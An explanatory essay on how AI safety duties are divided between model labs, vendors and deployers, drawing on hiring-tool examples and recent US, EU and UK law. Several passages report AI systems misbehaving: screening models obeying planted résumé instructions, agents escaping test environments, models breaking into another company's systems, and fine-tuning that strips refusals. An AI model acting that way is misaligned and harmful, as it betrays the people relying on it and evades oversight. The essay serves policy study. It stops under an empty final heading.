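# Context-sensitive and uniform approaches to AI safety guidance across the value chain

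## The AI value chain and two separate choices in safety guidance

The AI value chain, which some writers call the AI supply chain, is the series of firms and people that build, adapt, host, sell and use an AI system. A fairly small number of companies train foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be adapted by other firms to many tasks, and many more companies build products on them. Governments, standards bodies and courts therefore have to decide what to ask of each firm, and people who work on AI safety disagree. One camp favours demands that vary with the type of system and its use, and wants all the firms to share them. The other favours common rules that put the main duties on the firms that train the models.

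The AI value chain is more like a network than a line. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model providers, searched public documents for their business relationships, and found a network of about 9,700 organisations. It defines one firm as upstream of another when it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, so a firm can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. OpenAI, for instance, does research, supplies models to other companies and runs its own chatbot.

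### One hiring tool and the firms behind it

Suppose a lab trains a large language model. A software vendor builds a tool on it that reads résumés and scores applicants, a cloud firm hosts the tool, and a retailer uses it to decide whom to interview. Brown (2023) describes nearly the same chain in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Such tools are common, though nobody seems to know exactly how common. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) says that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI screening of some kind.

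The lab is the upstream developer, the firm that first trains the foundation model. Its staff know what went into the training data and where the model tends to fail, and they can retrain it. They do not know what the retailer is doing with it, and how much they can find out depends on how they release the model. If the vendor's software sends its queries to the lab's servers through an API (a controlled connection between two programs), the lab can forbid certain uses and even monitor them, as Brown points out. The lab cannot monitor the use of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and then run or change. Even over an API, the lab sees the résumés going in and the scores coming out, but not who got an interview.

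The vendor is a downstream developer, meaning a firm that changes someone else's model or builds an application on it. It can change a good deal without modifying the model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested 210 résumés for 14 jobs on four language models and asked for the verdict in six forms, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally tracked differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did, and in the two-way choices the order of the résumés affected which one the model picked. The researchers also tested attempts to manipulate the verdict. When an insider without the authority to do so asked for an override, the models complied about 65% of the time. Stating in the prompt who may approve exceptions, and keeping the résumé text separate from the instructions, could cut that to 1%. For instructions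 that applicants plant in their own résumés, the same safeguards could cut the rate from about 96% to below 6%.

In the example, the vendor would make most of those design decisions. The choice of model still matters, though, because the safeguards worked better with some models than with others. The vendor also has limited knowledge of the lab's training data, which it did not assemble, and may never learn how the tool performs on a particular employer's applicants.

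The cloud firm knows who its customers are and how much computing they buy, and it can cut them off. It would not normally inspect what they run.

The retailer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system for its own purposes. It knows the jobs, the applicants and what eventually happens to them. It picks the vendor, sets the cut-off score and decides whether a manager looks at the rejected applications. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026), employers often get only a high-level summary of the tool and cannot inspect its algorithm, even though they are legally liable for the result. The applicant sees the least, with no access to the scoring method or the criteria.

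*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, shows these blind spots in practice. Job applicants allege that screening tools from Workday, an HR software company, rejected them because of their age, race, sex or disability. The court has not decided whether that is true. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 the court declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the applicants had not shown that Workday controlled it. Workday's standard contract says that the customer owns its content, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The data is on Workday's servers, but Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that in July the court found it to be in password-protected customer accounts that Workday may not freely open. The May order also let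 Workday keep its own bias-testing data confidential, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Anyone trying to explain a skewed result would probably want both the vendor's tests, which employers cannot count on seeing, and the employers' applicant data, which the vendor cannot freely use.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no single actor has a complete picture of how the whole system works. Firms keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and some do not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when components are combined. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a résumé parser that shows no bias when tested alone but contributes to discrimination when combined with a certain ranking algorithm and cut-off. They also argue that even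 with full cooperation no one party could see enough to audit the integrated system. That seems too strong, since their argument rests on a literature review and a reading of the law, and one of their own remedies is an audit of the integrated system, which assumes that the parties can pool enough information to do one.

The EU AI Act has its own names for these roles and calls its version of a foundation model a general-purpose AI model. Under the Act, a provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the Act's roles as model providers, system providers and deployers, which in the example are the lab, the vendor and the retailer. A firm that makes a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change to a system that affects its compliance or intended purpose,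 can become the provider. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that a person who uses AI privately is not a deployer under the Act. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" differently, for the intermediate firms that adapt a model, and call the retailer the "user".

### Guidance, regulation and liability

People on both sides talk about "rules" for the chain, but they may mean different instruments. Voluntary guidance describes good practice and carries no penalty of its own. The US standards agency NIST publishes some, and companies also write their own. Brown mentions, for example, a set of practices for releasing language models that Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs adopted. Binding regulation sets duties in advance and gives an authority the power to enforce them. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to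 have the tools audited for bias every year and publish a summary.

Liability begins with an injury, after which someone sues and a court decides who pays. The injured person often has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed to take care, but strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software.

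How hard it is to divide duties among firms depends on whether the duties come from regulation, court rulings or voluntary guidance. A regulator has to say beforehand which firm must do what. A court can wait for the facts, and in product liability it can hold everyone in the chain of commerce liable to the injured person and let them sort out who ultimately pays, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains. Voluntary guidance can address every firm at once, because firms aren't fined for ignoring it. So even if the objection that shared duties are unworkable is strong against a statute, it may be rather weak against voluntary guidance.

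The question of allocation still arises in court, however. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court in the Workday case accepted that the company could count as its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court contrasted this with a spreadsheet. Strydom explains that if an employer uses one to filter out everybody over 40, the software company is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. In filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday replies that it "made none of the decisions they challenge" and that each customer switches on and configures the features. A hearing on whether the applicants can sue as a class is due in March 2027.

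### What varies, and who carries it

Two choices tend to get merged in this debate. One is whether demands vary with context. Context-sensitive guidance changes what it demands with the use, the type of system, the form of release or the role of the firm, while uniform rules ask the same of every firm or model in scope, whatever the use. The other choice is which firms carry the duties. All four combinations are possible:

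| | Every firm in the chain | Model developers alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Same demands whatever the use** | Traditional product liability, under which each firm that made or sold a defective product answers to the injured person | California's SB 1047 (vetoed), under which developers of covered models would have had to assess them for critical harm before release |
| **Demands vary with context** | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, with one set of duties for the provider and another for the deployer | The European Parliament's 2023 proposals for model providers, with different duties for different types of model |

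The examples are imperfect. Product liability has exceptions for some component suppliers, and the Parliament's proposals, which Brown describes, were part of a larger bill that also covered other firms. Taken alone, the proposals still show that rules can be tailored without involving anyone downstream: providers of general-purpose AI would have had to share information with the firms building on it, providers of foundation models to manage risks and test their models, and providers of generative AI to disclose, among other things, a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. A lab knows which type of model it has built and how it has released it, so it can follow rules that depend on those facts much more easily than rules that depend on what a retailer does next year.

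That difference helps explain why the two choices so often go together. People who want demands to depend on the final use tend to look to downstream firms, because those firms know what the use is. Regulating only the lab means relying on what can be observed there. Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves regulators with little besides technical properties, such as the amount of computing used in training, which are often poor proxies for harm. The link is only a tendency, however. For instance, evidence that downstream firms cannot cope with their duties is a reason not to spread duties along the chain, but it does not show that a chatbot for children and a coding assistant should face identical tests.

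The table's two columns also don't cover every option. New York's hiring law puts all its obligations on employers and none on vendors, so it is context-sensitive and the opposite of developer-only.

### Why general-purpose models made the question harder

Much of the existing toolkit for AI regulation dates from when most systems did one job. Wang and colleagues call these task-specific systems. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, such as loan applications and whether the borrowers repaid, and trains a model to predict the outcome of new cases. The developer holds back some of the past cases from training and compares the model's predictions for them with the actual outcomes, which tests the model on roughly the job it will do. The developer often builds the system together with the customer, so both know, or could foresee, most of the ways it might do harm. It therefore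 matters less which of them a rule applies to.

A general-purpose language model learns mainly by predicting missing words in very large amounts of text, and this training does not target any particular job. Its developer can test broad abilities such as reasoning, but good results are only limited evidence of how well the model will screen applicants for shop assistant jobs, especially after another firm has fine-tuned it (trained it further on the firm's own data) and written the prompts. Many eventual uses are hard or impossible to foresee, which matters for liability because courts seldom hold a firm responsible for harm it could not have foreseen. Wang and colleagues compare developers to telephone makers, who are not held responsible for crimes that people plan over the phone.

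Separating one firm's contribution from another's is also harder. Under a doctrine in American product law, the supplier of a component is liable only if the component was defective, if putting it into the larger product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. This depends on a court being able to tell the component from the product. Wang and colleagues argue that once a vendor has fine-tuned a model and built an application around it, nobody can cleanly separate the parts, and courts will have to reconstruct who changed what.

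In their view, the lab is still responsible, because upstream developers are few, powerful and able to control what they release. Brown adds that a single flaw in a foundation model can carry through to every product built on it. The use of one model in so many products therefore supports both camps. It prevents the lab from foreseeing what the retailer will do, but it also means that fixing a flaw at the lab may save hundreds of vendors from having to fix it themselves.

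The contrast with older systems is one of degree. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe hiring systems that combine parsers, ranking algorithms and scoring models from several suppliers, a problem that can arise without a general-purpose model. The hiring tool in the example has a single purpose, which its vendor knows about as well as the maker of any task-specific system would, but the lab works without knowing the final use.

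### Where the sides part

The dispute is about four questions. The first is whether the danger lies in what a model can do in anyone's hands or in particular uses, such as rejecting job applicants. The second is who is able to act. Model providers generally have more expertise and resources, as *Regulating AI Agents* observes, while system providers and deployers are better placed to understand the setting. The third is how duties change incentives, since a duty on the vendor might make the lab less careful, and a duty on the lab might lead the vendor and the retailer to stop checking. The fourth is whether firms can follow divided duties, and authorities can enforce them, when it is hard to tell whose part of the system caused the harm.

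## The case for guidance that varies with context and shares duties

Advocates of context-sensitive safety guidance point out that the same model, doing the same task, can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so they argue that the firms that control the setting should carry some of the duties. Safety engineers have long thought this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. People who work on the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones, more often study dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb.

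### What the industry groups asked for

Much of the industry's case dates from 2024, when NIST published a first draft of voluntary guidance on the misuse of foundation models and addressed it mainly to upstream developers. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, objected that the risk of a task depends on its purpose. Summarising the lunch options at a local restaurant is technically the same task as summarising potential threats from a terrorist organisation, but the risk is different.

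The Alliance argues that a lab cannot foresee every use, and that firms closer to the use are often better able to reduce the risk. Before a company can rely on a model for important work, somebody has to define the task, choose the model, gather data, adapt the model, add safeguards, assess the risks and monitor the results. Different firms handle different steps, and each step can introduce or reduce risk.

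However, the lunch example fits NIST's draft poorly. The draft was about misuse, but summarising terrorist threats is risky mainly because someone may act on a mistake. The Alliance makes the example fit by counting a deployer's accidents as misuse, which is broader than the word's usual meaning.

The Alliance's objection about open-weight models is stronger. The draft recommended that developers be able to withdraw a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release. A lab can do none of this to copies already downloaded, so the advice comes close to ruling out open release. The Alliance did accept that open-weight developers should identify the most significant misuse risks, red-team the model (have testers attack it) and fine-tune it before release, and give downstream firms user guides and safety tools. It also accepted that they should collect reports of harmful outputs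 and security flaws after release.

Still, a lab's inability to recall a model is also a reason for stricter checks before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in UK policy.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group of nearly 400 companies, complained that the draft treated foundation models as too much alike. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) asked for guidance that varies with the type of model, and especially with how open it is. Openness is a matter of degree, since a lab may let customers query a model through an API, fine-tune it through the API, download its weights or see its training data. SIIA favoured judging models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond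 what existing tools allow. It also listed architecture, training methods and computing needs as relevant differences, but did not explain what a firm should do differently for a diffusion model (the kind used in many image generators), for example.

SIIA also wanted the guidance to cover the whole value chain, because the risk of misuse depends heavily on who uses a model and how. Abbate and Lekas, who signed the submission, call this "shared responsibility" in their summary. SIIA cared about voluntary guidance because lawmakers sometimes copy it into law. Its example was Colorado's 2024 AI law, which incorporated NIST guidance. A practice that open-weight developers cannot follow does little harm as advice but much more if it becomes a legal requirement.

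In June 2026, BSA, a software industry association, proposed the simpler principle that a company's responsibilities should fit its role. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* distinguishes developers, deployers and "integrators", which build someone else's model into an application. Like the firms in the hiring example, each knows its own part of the work and little about the rest. BSA uses privacy law as a precedent, since it separates firms that decide how and why to process personal data from firms that process it on their instructions. The comparison is imperfect, because a data processor follows its customer's instructions, while a lab makes most of its important decisions before it meets the customer.

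### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

The trade groups mostly appeal to what each firm knows. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that even a very well-trained model would lack facts it needs. They published the piece in March 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology.

1. Whether a piece of text does harm often depends on facts outside the text. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link.
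2. The model does not have those facts, and a user with bad intentions can leave them out of the request.
3. A model that cannot tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones can only help with both or refuse both. To avoid writing phishing emails, it would have to stop writing emails.
4. Refusing both usually costs too much, since it would block marketing and other ordinary uses.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They think jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its own rules, may be fixable. Their argument doesn't depend on jailbreaks, because a model that never broke a rule would still write a phishing email.

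They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general. Someone spreading disinformation can ask a model only for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

The fourth premise needs the most scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed nonconsensual sexual images as an exception to their rule. They corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented, which means the case fits the rule. But they add that many developers make their models refuse all requests for nudes, and they consider this tradeoff worthwhile. If blanket refusal sacrifices little enough, the lab can deal with the problem in the model. Someone who thinks the world can manage without chatbot help on certain parts of virology could accept the first three premises and still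 want labs to block that help.

The essay acknowledges that the second premise also has a limit. A single request reveals little, but a firm that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes the attack that followed. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

They say that the argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to bias, accidents, reward hacking (a system scoring well without doing what its designers wanted) and adversarial inputs. Some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and they want labs to train models to refuse to produce these. They also agree that it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on its legal or medical advice. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*,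 a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, and the original essay nearly concedes it by making these exceptions.

The essay also predates a kind of failure that can happen without an ill-intentioned user hiding the purpose of a request. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, AI agents have recently broken out of test environments.

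*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) is a better source on ordinary failures. Terren, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, would judge the organisation that uses the system as well as the system itself: what the organisation stands to gain, whether its staff can spot problems, and whether people can challenge its decisions. Terren notes that the EU AI Act puts a multinational with in-house lawyers and audit procedures in the same risk class as a small HR platform with an off-the-shelf tool.

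However, one of Terren's examples supports duties at both ends of the chain. A hiring system ranked candidates lower if they had attended women's colleges. Terren blames past hiring decisions and a lack of oversight, rather than a technical failure. But the system had learned the bias from those decisions, and its developer could have looked for it before any employer used the system.

### Britain's use-based policy

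British policy has followed a similar idea since March 2023, when the government decided in a white paper against a dedicated AI law and asked existing regulators to apply common principles in their own fields. The rules that apply therefore depend on how AI is used. A retailer that screens applicants with AI is subject to equality and data protection law, much as it would be if it screened them another way.

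By late 2026 the policy was still in place but faced criticism. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate the regulators. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it also argues that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and less ability to prevent harm. The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and deployers, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, and that it has set no timetable for a bill.

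Ministers are nevertheless moving towards more direct control of developers. In October they proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a plan for an international agreement under which developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work.

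The human rights committee asks for a risk-based system, in which rules vary with how AI is used. But it objects to how duties are divided, arguing that relying on existing law has let the strongest firms in the value chain push responsibility onto weaker ones.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 divided duties between developers and deployers. It applied to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions in fields such as employment, housing, health care and insurance, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, according to Krieg DeVault, another law firm. EPIC, a privacy group, adds that deployers had to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems.

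None of this took effect. The state postponed the start from February to June 2026, industry criticised the law, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. It is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

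The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but still gives developers and deployers different duties. In the hiring example, the vendor must tell the retailer the tool's purpose, its known harmful uses, the kinds of data used to train it (as far as the vendor knows) and its limitations. The vendor must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and give notice of significant updates. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the tool's role in the decision. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider, though only as far as that is "commercially reasonable".

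The lab would often have no duties under the law. The law covers the maker of a component only if the maker intended, marketed or contracted for its use in such decisions, or did something similar. It also exempts a maker that does not actually know that someone has built its component into such a tool. A lab selling general-purpose access to its model could probably avoid these duties, so in practice the law mostly divides them between the vendor and the employer.

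The details were still in dispute when the state held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

Colorado's reversal is weak evidence against dividing duties. The first law never took effect, so nobody learned whether firms could comply with it. Critics said its obligations would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. They were mainly objecting to how much the law required, and the legislature responded by requiring less of both groups while keeping the division between them. The episode suggests, however, that strict duties on thousands of ordinary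 businesses are hard to sustain politically.

### Whether the argument is a way to shed duties

Many of the people making this case work for firms that would have less to do if they won. The AI Alliance offered NIST a choice between covering the whole chain and asking less of the initial developer. The second option would reduce the lab's burden without adding to anyone else's. SIIA warned that companies might hesitate to publish information about misuse risks for fear of legal liability, a concern more about the companies' exposure than about safety. BSA also gives the deployer more of the work. In its main example, the foundation model developer can describe issues with the model's design and training, while the deployer checks the use, arranges human oversight, reviews outputs and handles complaints. BSA doesn't include fixing the model, which is the most useful thing the lab can do.

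SIIA can reply that its members include both upstream and downstream firms, so a duty that one member avoids may fall on another. This weakens the objection slightly, but all of its members would gain if NIST relabeled difficult practices as "aspirational", as SIIA also requested.

A better reply is that people with no product to sell accept the central premise, including Narayanan and Kapoor, Terren and, in its way, the Joint Committee on Human Rights. But they do not conclude that labs should do less. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers morally ought to bear some of the social costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. The committee shares BSA's principle that responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent harm, but it concludes that the law should target developers, because it thinks deployers are often badly placed to identify risks.

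The claim that context matters has good independent support, so the commercial motive does not discredit it. The motive is a reason to be suspicious of the further conclusion that less should be asked of the lab, on which the independent writers and the trade groups disagree. A fair test of any such proposal is whether it names the firm that will take over each duty the lab gives up.

### Whether shared responsibility leaves anyone responsible

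If everyone is responsible, each firm can blame another. Narayanan and Kapoor, who support this position, call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and say that nobody yet understands well how to allocate liability for it. They suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because this would make accountability easy, since a company would be liable only if its model's safety guarantees failed.

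The usual answer is to give each firm its own duties rather than one shared duty, as Colorado's new law does. If an applicant sues over discrimination, the court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. The law also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, which blocks the kind of transfer the British committee complained about. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the risk of liability may lead firms to continue the assessments the legislature no longer requires.

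That answers much of the objection, at least on paper, but it relies on legal mechanisms that voluntary guidance lacks. The objection still applies when a trade association asks NIST to recognise "shared responsibility" and no statute or contract specifies who does what.

Even Colorado's version has gaps. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for, so the two may argue about what the documentation allowed. The Colorado General Assembly also chose not to create a new right to collect the full damages from whichever firm can pay. Unless existing law already gives that right, an applicant who wins against a bankrupt vendor and a solvent retailer may recover only the retailer's share.

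The largest gap in the law concerns the lab that built the foundation model. If the bias came from that model and the lab falls outside the law's definition of a developer, the statute requires the court to divide fault between the vendor and the retailer. The vendor may then have to pay for a flaw that it did not create and perhaps could not have found, unless its contract with the lab lets it recover the money.

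## The case for common rules aimed mainly at model developers

People who favour common rules for model developers would start with the labs, which Colorado's new law often leaves out. They give several reasons, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

### Why begin with the lab

A lab can examine a model during training, before anyone else has seen it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, are likely to arise at that stage, and that the people who later use the model will generally be unable to detect them. A retailer using a hiring tool, for example, won't find out whether the underlying model would lie to its developer. But labs don't know everything about their models either. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI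 Regulation* that users keep discovering abilities and faults after release. One user found a nonsense word that made GPT-3 malfunction, years after OpenAI had released it. What labs know, and what they miss, therefore supports both testing by the lab and a duty to keep monitoring the model after release.

Focusing on model developers also gives officials fewer firms to supervise. The value chain contains thousands of organisations, but Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier firms at five to ten. Officials who understand the technology are scarce, and they can supervise ten firms much more closely than thousands. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls upstream developers a sensible starting point for regulation because they generally have the resources to reduce risks effectively. Caputo (2025) adds that this approach places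 the burden on the big companies that can best bear it rather than on users.

Rules for model developers also have leverage, because a correction to a model that a lab runs on its own servers can reach every product built on it. Failures can spread in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an attacker who uses ordinary web pages to hide instructions for a system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations use. Many businesses' software could then malfunction at once, even if the model had no especially dangerous abilities. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because the lab cannot update copies that other people hold. Williams and colleagues also note that a downstream developer may be able to undo the lab's work, for example by fine-tuning a model that refuses to discuss chemical weapons until it stops refusing.

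The gravest harms may not involve a regulated sector. Rules for hospitals, banks or police forces apply to organisations that a regulator can easily identify. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen doesn't belong to any of these sectors and wouldn't comply with requirements such as impact assessments. Anderljung and colleagues point out that in 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, which meant that many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. The developer may be the last law-abiding organisation to control a dangerous capability before it spreads.

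Finally, a lab may use a model only inside the company, leaving no vendor or separate deployer to regulate. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report gave the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A use-based law could still treat the lab as a user, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law could cover a lab that used its own model to trade on financial markets. But a law written for hiring and lending would not normally cover a lab that uses a model for research. This is probably the argument for developer duties that advocates of use-based rules find hardest to answer.

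### From regulating models to regulating firms

*Frontier AI Regulation* was an early and influential statement of this position. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They were concerned with foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and they identified three problems:

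1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them.
2. Safeguards on a released model can fail, because people keep finding new ways around them.
3. Models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it meant to share only with approved researchers. Within a week, users had posted the weights online.

Each problem makes the others worse. By the time anyone discovers a dangerous capability, criminals or hostile governments may already have the model. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to start before release. They proposed safety standards, disclosure to regulators and enforcement, perhaps including licences. Their case was based on a forecast, because they did not think the models of 2023 were yet this dangerous.

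They also needed a way to identify these models, and suggested starting with those trained with a very large amount of compute. A footnote mentioned 10^26 operations, possibly more than anyone had used at the time. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the appeal of this measure: training compute was strongly correlated with what a model could do, regulators could measure it fairly easily, and a high threshold automatically exempted smaller developers.

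Ball and Ramakrishnan think that training compute has become a poor measure. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by doing more computing when it responds to a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month. The operations used in training are also hard to count. A lab may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run, and a statute would have to state whether that computing counts. If the law instead covered any model found to be dangerous, a lab could avoid regulation by not looking for dangers.

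Their solution is to regulate the firm. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare frontier labs to banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a manufacturer's actions don't usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A lab can likewise create risks that no test of a single model would reveal. For example, spies may steal an algorithm, an employee may sabotage the safety systems, or two models that are fairly safe separately may be dangerous together.

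This is partly a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely agree, but they expect the frontier firms, or those acting for them, to build and control the most widely used systems around the models. They therefore still focus on the same few firms. The reply doesn't work for the hiring tool, where the vendor builds the system. It works better for the risks they mainly have in mind, such as deceptive models and large cyberattacks.

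They consider two objections. The first is that a lab might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts have long experience with this tactic and that it would be conspicuous among so few firms. The second is that dangerous capabilities might spread to cheaper models from firms the law doesn't cover. They find this much harder to address, and admit that they have no very good answer beyond heavy spending on defences and continued supervision of the frontier.

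### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws of broadly this kind. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The official texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

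The definitions are nearly identical, and they set thresholds for both the model and the firm. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure from the 2023 footnote. A "large frontier developer" has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

All three laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count, which is close to the marginal-risk test that SIIA wanted.

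A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, when it considers a model too dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it responds to incidents. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part in them. The main differences are in timing and enforcement.

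| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Summaries of risk from internal use** | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
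| **Independent audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| **Filing with the state** | No general disclosure statement | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a fee |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

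Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois fines. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require that the auditor read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

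An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis. The legislature removed that requirement, and a later Assembly analysis shows that the maximum fine was cut from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that these state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because labs sell the same models across the country.

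### How uniform the rules are

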